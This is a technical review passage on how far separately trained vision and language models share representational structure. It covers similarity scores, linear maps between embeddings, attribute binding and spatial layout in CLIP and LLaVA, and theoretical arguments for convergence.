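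The appendix describes two other differences between the scores. Koepke and colleagues searched for the best layers separately for the within-class score, using 150 classes with 30 photographs each. The 77–85% and the 51–58% may therefore come from different layers, so no single pair of layers has to do well on both. They also calculated the order within each class separately and averaged the results. If "in snow" corresponds to one direction for dogs and a different one for trucks, the within-class score won't change, but comparisons between dogs and trucks will get worse.

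A score can also be a high percentage of its ceiling because the ceiling is low. Vision models agree less when a gallery has no easy matches. Their nearest-neighbour scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 with twenty photographs per class, when each model could pick neighbours from the same class, but from 0.48 to 0.68 with only one photograph per class. So 80% of a within-class ceiling may be a lower score than 80% of a ceiling for class averages.

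The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's. Vision and language models agree well on how classes relate to each other. They agree less on how individual differences change that arrangement, though they still agree considerably on the order within a class. That order may consist largely of simple contrasts, such as whether a car is in a street or a showroom, since ImageNet has no labels for anything finer.

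### An independent check

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, made a similar comparison without class labels. They compared DINOv2 with two text-only models, MPNet and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, on COCO and Wikipedia pairs. They grouped similar items with a clustering algorithm and found that agreement was substantially stronger between the group centres than inside each group.

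This is consistent with the high within-class figures from ImageNet, because those are expressed as shares of the agreement between two vision models. Distances within a tight group vary little, so agreement there should be harder to achieve for any two models, including two of the same kind.

Two further tests by Schnaus and colleagues also point to coarse structure. In the first, the ten largest directions captured most of the agreement, and it took far more randomly chosen directions to capture as much. In the second, removing differences among very similar or very dissimilar items changed the scores less than removing differences in the middle range. Most of the agreement came from pairs with cosine similarities between 0 and 0.6. Very close pairs, which matter most for telling one car from another, added little.

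The same researchers also fitted a rotation without any image-caption pairs. Their method groups the pictures and the captions separately, matches the groups by their similarities, and then repeatedly improves the rotation and the matching. For 21 combinations of separately trained models on COCO, an average of 15.4% of candidates lay closer to an item than its true match did, compared with 50% for chance and 0.06% for the jointly trained CLIP. Because the map is a rotation, it can use only what the two sets of distances have in common. That was enough to place a picture near captions about similar things, but not to find its own caption.

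### Longer captions help only up to a point

Short captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, which could explain much of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions raised the scores, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Within classes, they stopped at about 100 words. Agreement between language models was high at every caption length.

The researchers repeated the test on the 1,024 Wikipedia images, again with captions by Gemini. As the captions got longer, RSA between vision and language models rose from 0.48 to 0.64, levelling off at about 250 words. Pairs of language models scored 0.92 to 0.99. Wikipedia's original captions gave lower agreement than even the shortest generated ones, and they reduced the agreement between two language models from different families to 0.75.

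Detail also helps when people write the captions. Herbst and colleagues had a language model shorten DOCCI's long descriptions to as little as a tenth of their length, and agreement with vision models fell for the same images. The benefit of detail therefore does not depend on Gemini's way of describing pictures.

### Is the detail missing, or arranged differently?

Koepke and colleagues give two reasons why a vision model and a language model might disagree. The caption may lack something that the image contains, or both models may represent the same information but arrange it differently. They argue that the remaining gap is mostly due to this difference in arrangement, since more words would otherwise have closed it. They compare the two models to animals with different Umwelten, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular species perceives it.

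The plateau in the scores does not establish this, because a longer caption may not contain the missing detail. Gemini wrote all seven captions for a photograph in a single reply, so the longer ones may mostly elaborate on what the shorter ones mention. For the longest, Gemini was told to keep adding detail until it reached 1,000 words, which encourages padding. Even a careful description can include the fact that a car faces left but omit the exact angle, the shape of each reflection or the texture of the road. Koepke and colleagues themselves write that text captures spatial and textural structure only to a limited extent.

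The high agreement between language models does not settle this question either, because they all received the same text. If the text omits the angle of the car, the models can agree perfectly without representing the angle. A better test would be to reconstruct the photograph from its caption and see what was lost, which Koepke and colleagues propose as future work.

A detail in the caption can also be lost in the vector. The vector is an average over the caption's tokens, so six words about the make of a car are only about 1% of the average for a 500-word description. Later tokens can carry some of that information forward, but nothing in training requires them to preserve it for comparison with images.

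Schnaus and colleagues found that CKA with DINOv2 depends a good deal on how a caption is turned into a vector. They had Qwen3-8B write what a caption's scene would look like, then averaged the vectors of the generated text instead of those of the caption. This raised CKA by 0.099 on short COCO captions but lowered it by 0.144 on DOCCI's long captions. With a smaller Qwen3 and only the first sentence of each DOCCI caption, the new method again raised CKA, by 0.087. They suggest that the language model can fill in visual detail that a short caption omits but can add little to a long one. These changes are large enough that a different way of making the vectors might also move the point at which longer captions stop helping.

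### Could a linear map correct the arrangement?

If both models contain the detail, a linear map can still work even when RSA is low. Suppose four photographs show a Ford and a Toyota, each from the side and from the front. In the invented vectors below, the first number represents the make and the second represents the pose.

| Photograph | Vision vector | Language vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, side | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
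| Ford, front | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Toyota, side | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Toyota, front | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |

The vision model groups the cars by pose, so the nearest neighbour of the Ford seen from the side is the Toyota seen from the side. The language model groups them by make, so the nearest neighbour of that same photograph is the other picture of the Ford. No photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both models, and RSA is 0.5. But a matrix that triples the first number in each vision vector and divides the second by three produces the matching language vector. The two models contain the same information and differ only in how heavily they weight each part.

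If the captions omitted the pose, the second number would be 0 in every language vector, and no map, linear or not, could recover the pose from them. A linear map would also fail if the two models related pose to make in different ways for different kinds of car.

*What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which comparing distances misses a strong linear relation. The researchers compared chest CT scans with radiologists' reports, using image encoders that had never trained on scans paired with reports. CKA was only 0.01 to 0.09, compared with 0.21 to 0.57 on COCO. But in one pair of models, a weighted sum of the scan's numbers correlated at 0.87 with a weighted sum of the report's numbers over 2,025 patients. Chance can't explain so high a correlation across that many patients, because the researchers had first reduced each model to 64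 directions.

The directions that the two models shared held only 8% of the variation in the scans and 7% of that in the reports, so they hardly affected the distances. A method that matches scans to reports without known pairs began to work after Sun and colleagues stretched the shared directions of the scan vectors eightfold and corrected directions that the method had reversed. The average share of candidates closer than the true match fell from 50% to 32%. On COCO, shrinking the shared directions to a quarter raised this share from 29.3% to 48.8%, close to chance, while the strongest correlation only fell from 0.94 to 0.93.

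A fitted matrix can do this stretching itself. With 200 pairs of scans and reports, Sun and colleagues used ridge regression to map scans into a language model, where a classifier trained on reports then tested for 18 findings, such as fluid around the lungs. A scan with a finding scored higher than one without it 75.4% of the time, compared with 73.3% for CT-CLIP, which was trained jointly on scans and reports from about 20,000 patients. With 1,600 pairs, ridge regression reached 80.9%, better than six other methods of fitting a map, including Procrustes alignment, which does not allow stretching.

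Weak relations take more pairs to find. If r is the square of the correlation along a shared direction, and each model has been reduced to d directions, the direction becomes detectable in theory with more than

n = d(1 + 1/r)

pairs. For the nine shared directions in the CT data, this gives between 145 and 1,032 pairs. A map fitted on a few hundred pairs can therefore miss a fine distinction that a linear map could carry.

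These results make it plausible that a linear map would recover some of the order of photographs within each ImageNet class where the models disagree under RSA. They do not show how much, because whether a scan shows fluid is a yes-or-no category, while the order within a class depends on many small differences. Koepke and colleagues' truncation test cannot distinguish a small direction that the other model lacks from one that it weights differently. Fitting a map on some photographs from each class and testing it on the order of the others would distinguish these two cases.

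The choice of measure may also explain why *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* reached a more optimistic conclusion. It reports that separately trained vision and language models share fine gradations of meaning that follow human judgments, not only coarse categories. Its ridge regression can adjust the weight of each direction before the models are compared, while Koepke and colleagues compared the distances without adjustment. Two models could therefore agree on fine distinctions by the first measure but not by the second.

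## Do spatial layout and the combination of parts carry across?

A photograph shows which things are present, but also which of them is red, which is on the left and who is chasing whom. These relations and attributes are compositional content, which depends on how the parts combine. A linear map that takes a picture to the right region of the language model's space has probably carried over "dog" and "cat". But that region contains both "a dog chases a cat" and "a cat chases a dog", so reaching it doesn't show that the map has carried over who is chasing whom.

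### Why a sum loses the combination

Suppose that a language model made a caption's vector by adding up the vectors of its words. Then

red + cube + blue + sphere = blue + cube + red + sphere

so "red cube, blue sphere" and "blue cube, red sphere" would have the same vector. A matrix gives equal outputs for equal inputs, and so does any other function, so no map could separate the two captions afterwards. The same goes for "cube left of sphere" and "sphere left of cube". Averaging doesn't help, because an average is a sum divided by a fixed number.

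A real language model computes each word's vector partly from the other words in the sentence, so even an average over the caption can reflect word order. A vision encoder's patch vectors can likewise reflect each patch's position and surroundings. The question is how much of this information the vectors keep, and whether the two models represent it in compatible ways.

A linear map needs both spatial layout and the combination of parts. Suppose a vision model organises scenes by position and a language model organises them by object. The vision model represents each scene with three numbers, which give the colour on the left, the colour on the right and the cube's side (1 for left, −1 for right). The language model uses one number, which gives the cube's colour. In both models, 1 stands for red and −1 for blue when a number gives a colour.

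| Scene, from left to right | Vision vector | Language vector |
|---|---|---|
| red cube, blue sphere | (1, −1, 1) | 1 |
| red sphere, blue cube | (1, −1, −1) | −1 |
| blue cube, red sphere | (−1, 1, 1) | −1 |
| blue sphere, red cube | (−1, 1, −1) | 1 |

The vision vectors of the two red-cube scenes add up to (0, 0, 0), and so do those of the two blue-cube scenes. A linear map would therefore have to give both pairs the same total, but the language numbers add up to 2 for the red cubes and −2 for the blue ones. Adding a constant to the map wouldn't help, because it would shift both totals equally. This follows from the rule from Gideoni and colleagues that every linear relation among the sources must also hold among the targets.

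In this example, both models contain enough information to determine the cube's colour. Getting it from the vision vector takes two steps, finding the cube's side and then reading the colour on that side, and a fixed matrix can't make the second step depend on the first. If the vision model also had a number for the cube's colour, the matrix could copy it. A linear map can therefore carry a combination across only if the source model represents the combination itself in some direction, not just the facts needed to work it out.

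### Altered photographs and scrambled captions

In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla tested separately trained models by altering the inputs. They paired DINOv2 with the text-only models BLOOM and OpenLLaMA, using 1,000 captioned photographs from COCO, and fitted ridge regressions to predict caption vectors from picture vectors and vice versa. For each number in the vector, they measured the correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out items, then averaged these correlations to get the score.

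The altered photographs were grey, rotated by 15 degrees, or showed only the objects or only the background. The altered captions kept only the nouns or only the nouns and verbs, or had all their words in random order. The table shows t-statistics for the drop in score across eight pairs of models. Values above about 2.4 are unlikely to be due to chance, and negative values mean the score rose. The last two columns come from a repeat with three other families of language models (Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM).

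| Change | Picture to caption | Caption to picture | Picture to caption, other families | Caption to picture, other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | −1.3 | −0.8 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Rotated | −3.1 | −1.8 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Objects only | 7.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 21.4 |
| Background only | 11.7 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| Nouns only | 3.6 | no drop | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Nouns and verbs | 5.4 | no drop | 3.7 | 3.6 |
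| Scrambled | 22.8 | no drop | 9.8 | 8.9 |

A t-statistic measures how consistent a drop is across the eight pairs, not how large it is. The pairs share models, so they are not eight independent tests. Still, removing the objects clearly reduces the agreement between models, which fits the evidence that they agree mainly on kinds of things.

He, Trott and Khosla conclude from the scrambled captions that word order matters, especially when predicting language from vision. But in the other direction, with BLOOM and OpenLLaMA, scrambled captions predicted the picture vectors as well as normal captions did, so word order did not help the map predict the picture. The large drop from picture to caption may occur simply because a random order changes a caption's vector in ways that no picture could predict. Captions reduced to nouns don't show who does what, yet they lowered the score less than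 scrambled captions, which keep every word.

In the other three families, scrambling lowered the score in both directions, so it disturbs something that helps the map. That could be the relations between the things in the picture, or the language model's processing of individual words, which the model learned from normal sentences.

Averaging the vectors of several captions of one photograph also raised the scores, up to about ten captions. This worked even when the captions were scrambled or contained only nouns. Captions of the same photograph mostly mention the same things but vary in sentence structure, so we would expect this result if the agreement came mainly from the things mentioned.

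None of the changes to the photographs tests layout well. The pictures that show only the objects keep every object in its place, and a rotation of 15 degrees leaves the left-hand object on the left. A better test would mirror photographs whose captions mention left or right.

The same study used 1,000 prompts for an image generator, each with two generated pictures and a record of which one people preferred. The preferred pictures aligned better with the prompts in every pair of models (t = 19.8 from prompt to picture and 10.2 in the reverse direction). People may prefer a picture because it gives the right colour to the right object, or because it is clearer or shows the main object more plainly. The comparison doesn't separate these reasons, so it is weak evidence that the combination of parts carries across.

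In a stricter test, a model sees two captions with the same words in different orders and chooses the one that fits the picture. The next two sets of experiments use this test on CLIP, whose image and text encoders were trained together. They therefore show how an image encoder and a text encoder can fail to share information about how parts are combined, but not how well separately trained models would do.

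### Cubes and spheres in CLIP

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) tested whether CLIP could choose the right label from five for computer-generated pictures of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders. When a picture showed two objects, two of the wrong labels swapped their colours. For a red cube beside a yellow sphere, these were "red sphere" and "yellow cube". In the spatial test, the wrong labels included the same two objects in the opposite arrangement.

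The researchers divided the combinations into three sets because they also trained other models on some of them. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP, without further training, on each set. Guessing would give 20%.

| Task | Training set | Validation set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape of a single object | 94.2% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Colour and shape with two objects | 27.0% | 7.2% | 31.4% |
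| Spatial relation | 26.8% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

CLIP recognised colours and shapes well, but apparently not which belonged together. A model that detected only red, yellow, a cube and a sphere in a picture could rule out most of the unrelated labels. Choosing at random among the remaining three would then give 33% accuracy. CLIP's results on the training and held-out sets are close to this, and only 1.5% of its errors got both the colour and the shape wrong. In the spatial test, every wrong caption it chose named the right two objects. An accuracy of 0% means that CLIP consistently ranked a wrong caption above the right one, which can easily happen because the held-out set contained only two descriptions.

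Lewis and colleagues also trained several kinds of text vectors to match CLIP's frozen image vectors. One kind was the sum of the word vectors, as in the first example above. It scored 25% to 26% on all three sets of the spatial test because a sum contains the relation word but not the order of the objects. If the model picks the right relation half the time and guesses the order, it is right a quarter of the time.

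Text vectors that do depend on structure also failed to generalize to new combinations. When Lewis and colleagues represented each adjective as a matrix that acts on the noun's vector, accuracy with two objects was 99.4% on the training combinations but 0.08% on the held-out ones. CLIP itself, after further training on the task, dropped from 86.9% accuracy on the training combinations to 0.25% on the held-out ones. The researchers take this as a sign of a major limitation in how CLIP represents the visual world.

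### Present in each encoder but lost in the comparison

The failure could also arise when CLIP compares an image with a text, even if both encoders represent the combination. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* by examining each encoder separately. They trained linear probes to predict an attribute of a particular object, such as the cube's colour, from the vector for a scene with two objects. The test scenes used pairings of object and attribute that did not appear in training.

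The researchers used three sets of synthetic scenes. CLEVR contains simple coloured shapes, and PUG:SPAR contains animals whose attributes depend on their position. The researchers made PUG:SPARE to remove that dependence. The table compares the probes' results with how often CLIP chooses the right caption over one with the attributes swapped, where guessing gives 50%.

| Scenes | Probe on image vectors | Probe on text vectors | CLIP choosing the caption | CLIP with a fitted matrix |
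|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96% | 100% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 99% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

The probes succeeded even though the comparison failed. The paper measures the probes against random guessing among all the attributes, which gives an accuracy of 12% or 25%. A fairer baseline is about 50%, because a vector that encoded only which two colours were in the scene would already narrow the choice to two. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise the attributes in a scene without assigning them to objects, and probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The evidence for CLIP's image vectors is therefore strong, but the probe itself might account for part of the perfect result for text.

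In another test, a linear classifier had to tell from CLIP's image vectors whether a picture full of green spheres and red cubes also contained one red sphere. Red things and spheres are present either way, so the classifier had to detect the combination. It was right more than 80% of the time, with up to 35 objects in the picture. But the representation weakens in crowded scenes. When the probes had to name the colour of a particular object, their accuracy on images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

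A comparison can miss information that both vectors contain. For example, let b be 1 for an image or caption of "red cube, blue sphere" and −1 for "blue cube, red sphere". Suppose the image vector is (1, b, 0) and the text vector is (1, 0, b), where the first number represents the objects and colours present. CLIP compares the two with a dot product, which is 1 × 1 + b × 0 + 0 × b = 1 whether or not the caption is right. If a matrix first moves the text vector's third number into second place, the dot product becomes 2 for the right caption and 0 for the swapped one.

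Koishigarina and colleagues fitted such a matrix to CLIP's text vectors, leaving both encoders frozen. They replaced the dot product x·y between an image vector x and a text vector y with x·(Ay). They trained A so that each picture scored higher with its own caption than with other captions, including copies with the attributes swapped. This raised accuracy from near chance to between 94% and 97%. The directions that the probes used in the two encoders also became more alike, with their cosine similarity on CLEVR rising from 0.20 to 0.75.

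The matrix also helped with real photographs, although less. After the researchers fitted it on COCO, accuracy on SugarCrepe captions with swapped parts rose from 62% to 74%. On another benchmark, ARO, accuracy rose from 63% to 69% for attributes and from 63% to 82% for relations. Retraining all of CLIP on similar swapped captions gave 75%, 71% and 81% on the same three tests, so the matrix achieved nearly the same gains with far fewer trained parameters. The ARO figures may exaggerate the improvement, because research cited by Lewis and colleagues shows that a model can solve some ARO items without the picture.

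The tests differ, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the failure of Lewis and colleagues' retrained models. Koishigarina and colleagues note that the earlier test also requires generalising to new combinations, whereas their test of the matrix covers only assigning attributes to objects. A matrix might match the combinations in its training data and still fail on new ones, much as the connected systems in the zebra experiment failed to name missing concepts.

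CLIP's usual training rarely requires it to match how the parts of a scene are combined. To find the caption for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, it has to rule out captions about other scenes, and a list of the things present is usually enough for that. The same should apply to a map fitted between separately trained encoders on ordinary captions. If the map fails to distinguish the correct caption from a swapped one, such as "a blue cube and a red sphere", that is therefore weak evidence that the encoders lack the information. Probing each encoder separately and including swapped captions in the fit would give stronger evidence.

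### Left and right in the patches

An encoder can also contain information that never reaches the vector used for comparison. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compares CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same frozen image encoder. CLIP computes one vector for the whole image from the class token and compares it with one vector for the text. LLaVA passes 576 patch vectors to its language model.

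The main benchmark, What'sUp, has pairs of photographs that differ mainly in the position of an object, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. A pair counts as correct only if the model matches both pictures with the right captions, so random guessing scores 25%. The table also includes Winoground, whose paired captions use the same words in different orders, and MMVP, whose paired pictures differ in visible details although CLIP gives them similar vectors.

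| Pairs matched correctly | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right, What'sUp A | 1.9% | 93.2% |
| On or under, What'sUp A | 23.3% | 52.4% |
| Left or right, What'sUp B | 10.8% | 97.1% |
| In front or behind, What'sUp B | 7.8% | 52.9% |
| Winoground | 27.8% | 39.8% |
| MMVP | 14.0% | 36.0% |

CLIP scored far below chance on left and right because it nearly always chose the same caption for both pictures. That caption is right for one of the two, so its accuracy on single pictures was still 49%. LLaVA's success shows that the frozen encoder's output distinguishes left from right, but not that a linear map could extract this information, because LLaVA's connector and language model are both non-linear.

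To find out where the layout information was, Li, Koh and Du trained two more versions of LLaVA. The version that received all the patches matched 68.9% of the left-right pairs in What'sUp A, while the version that received only the class token matched 8.7%. The class-token version also did no better than guessing on single pictures. The layout information that the language model could learn to use must therefore be mainly in the patches.

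This matters for the tests on separately trained models, because Huh and colleagues, Herbst and colleagues, and He, Trott and Khosla all represented a picture by its class token. If DINOv2's class token also contains little about layout, these studies discarded most of the layout information before comparing the models. Averaging the patch vectors may not solve the problem, since an average ignores their order and keeps only what each vector contains about its own position. LiMBeR at least preserves the order, because it passes BEiT's patch vectors to GPT-J one by one.

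Giving CLIP access to its patches did not enable it to tell left from right reliably. When Li, Koh and Du trained new layers on the patches, the model correctly matched 9.7% of the left-right pairs in What'sUp A. Adding explicit position information raised this to 22.3%, which is still below chance. Switching to a text encoder made from a large language model lowered it to 10.7%. In a separate experiment, they trained the original CLIP further on LLaVA's data, with captions that reversed the relation, and it matched only 1.0%.

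However, a single vector can carry layout if a suitable network combines the patches first. The researchers converted generative models like LLaVA into encoders that produce one vector for a picture and one for a text. These encoders still outperformed CLIP when their vectors were compared by cosine similarity, so comparing single vectors is not in itself the obstacle.

### Does the encoder or the connector lose the detail?

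Two studies of similar systems looked for where information is lost between the picture and the answer. Both used image encoders trained jointly with text. In *Response Wide Shut* (2024), Chandhok, Fan and Sigal trained linear probes on the outputs of the image encoder and the connector, then compared the probes' results with the system's final answers. The table shows their results for the smaller of two LLaVA models. Guessing would give 25% for counting and for spatial relations.

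| Task | Image encoder | After the connector | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 97.8% | 97.4% | 94% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92% | 88% | 27.5% |
| Counting up to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| Left, right, above or below | below 49.6% | 49.6% | 63.0% |

The vectors that LLaVA's language model received clearly distinguished breeds and species, but the model rarely named them correctly. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the connector's training captions contained "dog" much more often than the name of the breed. GPT-J may have had similar trouble with BEiT's vectors.

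For spatial relations, they reach the opposite conclusion and blame the image encoder. They attribute LLaVA's better final answers to its language model's expectations about how objects are usually arranged. But LLaVA's larger version answered 73.0% correctly, compared with 49.0% for the probe after its connector. If all four relations are equally common for each pair of objects, expectations alone can't raise accuracy above 25%. In that case, the language model must be using spatial information that the probe missed.

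The probes might miss this information because of how the question is posed. A picture of a dog to the left of a cat also shows a cat to the right of a dog, so the correct answer depends on which animal the question asks about. If a probe received only the picture, it could learn whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but would then have to guess between two answers. It would be correct about 50% of the time, which is close to the figures for the probes on LLaVA.

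In *Lost in Space*, Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024) instead attribute the loss to the connector. They studied BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which connect an image encoder to a language model through a resampler, a small network that compresses the encoder's vectors into a smaller set. They trained linear probes on the resampler's output, first with the resampler frozen, then with both trained together. The probes had three tasks: locating the object that a phrase described, judging whether a caption gave the right relation between two objects, and judging whether a caption gave the right position of one object on a three-by-three grid.

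| Task | BLIP-2, frozen | BLIP-2, trained | InstructBLIP, frozen | InstructBLIP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the object | 30.3% | 71.7% | 19.9% | 69.3% |
| Judge a relation | 65.0% | 80.5% | 55.7% | 77.0% |
| Judge a grid position | 69.5% | 81.4% | 63.1% | 80.9% |

Guessing would give 50% on the two judging tasks, so the frozen resamplers kept some spatial information but not much. Using a four-layer probe instead of a one-layer probe raised BLIP-2's result for locating objects only to 34.5%, and probes on the resampler's earlier layers did no better on relations than probes on its last layer. Accuracy was higher for large objects near the centre of the picture. Pantazopoulos and colleagues think the resampler summarises the most central things because its original training never required it to represent the positions of objects.

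The trained resamplers are strong evidence that the image encoder's output contains information about layout. A resampler gets its information about a picture from that output, so training can teach it to keep positions but can't supply the positions in a new picture. Given this and LLaVA's results on left and right, most of the loss is unlikely to occur in the encoder. The encoder may still represent some relations poorly, since even the trained resamplers did badly on captions about adjacency and about which way something faces.

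### Do better-aligned encoders make fewer mistakes?

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether alignment between the two models predicts such errors in the finished system. They trained 37 versions of LLaVA that differed only in the image encoder, and all the encoders had the same architecture. Eleven encoders were standard models, including BEiT, MAE, DINOv2, some ImageNet classifiers and jointly trained models such as CLIP and SigLIP. The other 26 had been trained further for specific tasks, such as recognising emotions in faces or reading chest X-rays.

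The researchers measured the alignment between each image encoder and the language model with the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Higher alignment correlated with better results on four benchmarks where such systems often fail: Winoground, MMVP, VLMBias and VLMBlind. VLMBias asks for counts in altered pictures, such as a chicken with three legs, and VLMBlind has simple geometric tasks, such as following a line on a subway map. The correlation was close to zero on Bongard and OmniSpatial, which the researchers used as controls because both require reasoning.

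Someone choosing among these encoders could use alignment to predict which would fail less often on the four benchmarks, but the correlation doesn't show that raising an encoder's alignment would prevent failures. Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. Training with captions could raise both alignment and benchmark results without one causing the other, and further training on a narrow task could lower both by damaging the encoder in general. Many of the 37 encoders are variants of others, so they are not independent cases.

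The controls are meant to rule out the possibility that some encoders are better at everything. They work only if an encoder's quality could affect the results, which it might not if all 37 systems were close to guessing on such hard problems.

OmniSpatial is also an odd choice of control, because it tests spatial reasoning. If these systems misjudge layout because of poor alignment, better-aligned encoders should do better on it too. The positive result on VLMBlind supports that explanation, since its tasks are geometric and need less reasoning. But the nearest-neighbour score mostly reflects whether two models group the same kinds of scenes together, so an encoder could score well whether or not it represents which object is on the left.

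## Is the obstacle the linear map, or the data?

A linear map from a vision model to a language model can be inaccurate for three reasons. The image vector may lack information needed to predict the caption vector, it may contain that information in a form that a matrix cannot extract, or the researcher may have had too few image-caption pairs to find the best matrix. A non-linear map helps only with the second problem and more pairs help only with the third, so neither can make up for missing information.

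### Three kinds of error

Let x be an item's vision vector and z its language vector, and let E stand for the average over all items. The best prediction of z that any function could make from x is m(x), the average of z over all items with that vision vector. Write W for the best linear map, which a researcher could find with unlimited pairs, and Ŵ for the map fitted on the pairs available. (Both may include an added constant.) By a standard result in statistics, the total error is then

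E‖z − Ŵx‖² = E‖z − m(x)‖² + E‖m(x) − Wx‖² + E‖Wx − Ŵx‖²

The terms on the right are the errors from missing information, non-linearity and estimation, in that order. They add up exactly because the error that m leaves is uncorrelated with every function of x, and the error that W leaves is uncorrelated with every linear function of x.

In a hypothetical example, a vision model uses one number to represent how many people are in a street, and a language model uses one number to represent how strongly a caption suggests a crowd. People describe the same scene differently, so each kind of photograph has two equally likely captions.

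| Photograph | Vision number | Language number | Best prediction | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty street | −1 | −1 or 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A few people | 0 | −1 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Packed street | 1 | 2 or 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

Even the best prediction misses each caption by 1, so missing information accounts for a squared error of 1. The best line's predictions differ from the best ones by 0.5, 1 and 0.5, which adds an average squared error of 0.5. If a researcher has only two pairs, an empty street with −1 and a packed street with 2, the line through them predicts −1, 0.5 and 2, each 0.5 below the best line. That adds 0.25, for a total of 1.75.

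Missing information here means information that is missing from the vector, which may contain less than the photograph does. A better vision encoder could therefore reduce this error, even though no map can. Averaging several captions of each photograph also reduces it, because the average depends less on any one person's choice of words.

Estimation error can be the largest of the three. If the image vectors follow a normal distribution and the remaining error doesn't depend on them, least squares with d numbers per image and n pairs has an expected estimation error of

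d / (n − d − 1)

times the other two errors combined. With the 768 numbers of DINOv2's base version and 1,014 pairs, this is about 3.1. With 30,000 pairs it is about 0.03.

Balestriero and LeCun measured how adding pairs affects a rotation, which is less sensitive to the number of pairs. They matched DINOv2's vectors for 1,000 photographs from the Flickr30k collection with captions encoded by existing text models. With a rotation fitted on 1,014 pairs, the right caption ranked first for 13.5% of photographs with the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, 14.9% with BERT and 30.0% with MPNet. With the same encoders, fitting the rotation on about 30,000 pairs raised these figures to 24.0%, 27.3% and 48.1%. The low scores in studies with a few hundred or a thousand pairs are therefore partly due to the small number of pairs.

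### The two directions can fail for different reasons

Huh and colleagues give examples of information that only images or only text can capture well. A sentence can hardly describe what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Gideoni and colleagues use a simpler example, a picture filled with one colour and captioned "green". The picture determines the caption, but many shades of green would fit the same caption.

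Suppose a vision model represents plain coloured cards by one number, which is −3, −2 or −1 for three shades of green and 1, 2 or 3 for three shades of blue. A language model represents "green" as −1 and "blue" as 1. The best guess from caption to picture is the average shade, −2 for "green" and 2 for "blue". A linear map can make this guess by doubling the language model's number, so all the remaining error comes from the caption not specifying the shade. In the other direction, no information is missing, because the shade always determines the word. But the correct function gives −1 for all three greens and 1 for all three blues, which a linear map can't do.

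The best linear map leaves one seventh of the variance unexplained in each direction. A non-linear map would remove all of that error when predicting the caption from the picture, but none of it when predicting the picture from the caption. So you can't tell from a linear score alone whether the error comes from the linear map or the data. With longer vectors, the total error can also differ between the two directions.

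### Why a map should exist

Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence starts from an idealised world of separate events. A camera turns each event into a picture and a writer turns it into a sentence, with no two events sharing a picture or a sentence. One network learns, through a form of contrastive learning, to judge whether two pictures come from events close together in time, and another does the same with sentences.

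The best such network gives two observations a and b vectors whose dot product is

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together and c is a constant. The logarithm is their pointwise mutual information, which is high for things that occur together more often than chance would predict. If two kinds of event each make up 10% of observations and 4% of nearby pairs combine them in a given order, chance would give 1%, so the value is log 4, or about 1.4.

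Because the recordings are one-to-one, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do. Both networks therefore learn the same dot products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels when we compute distances, so the distances are identical. This means we can turn one set of vectors into the other by rotating it and adding a fixed vector. The networks can represent the dot products exactly only if the world also meets a smoothness condition.

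To support the argument, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur together in CIFAR-10 photographs and compared the result with the arrangement in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colour differences. Colour is a favourable case because text and pictures both contain a lot of evidence about it, and arranging colours takes only a few dimensions.

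The argument does not cover pictures and captions that lose different information. Huh and colleagues suggest that alignment would then be limited by the models' capacity and by the mutual information between the inputs (how much one reveals about the other), but they don't derive this limit.

### The theorem on separately trained encoders

In 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proved a more general result for joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. A JEPA learns to give similar vectors to two related inputs, called a positive pair, while another part of its training stops it from giving every input the same vector. The theorem makes several assumptions:

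- The world has a finite number of states, and each modality renders them one-to-one.
- The states are equally common in every modality, and training pairs up the same states equally often.
- Each encoder reaches the best possible solution, with unlimited data.
- That solution is unique apart from rotation.

Under these conditions, the vectors of any two encoders differ only by a rotation. This follows because a one-to-one rendering only relabels the states, so both encoders solve the same problem. If that problem has only one solution up to rotation, both must find it.

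Balestriero and LeCun prove the last assumption for one family of JEPAs, whose vectors must be whitened. Let p(s) be the frequency of state s and π(s, t) the probability that training pairs it with state t. Put these probabilities into a matrix K with the entries

K(s, t) = π(s, t) / √(p(s)p(t))

The encoder learns the k main patterns in this matrix, which are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, excluding a trivial constant eigenvector. If training often pairs animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles, for example, one of these patterns will separate the two groups. The solution is unique apart from rotation if the k-th eigenvalue is larger than the next one. If these eigenvalues are equal, the two encoders can learn different patterns.

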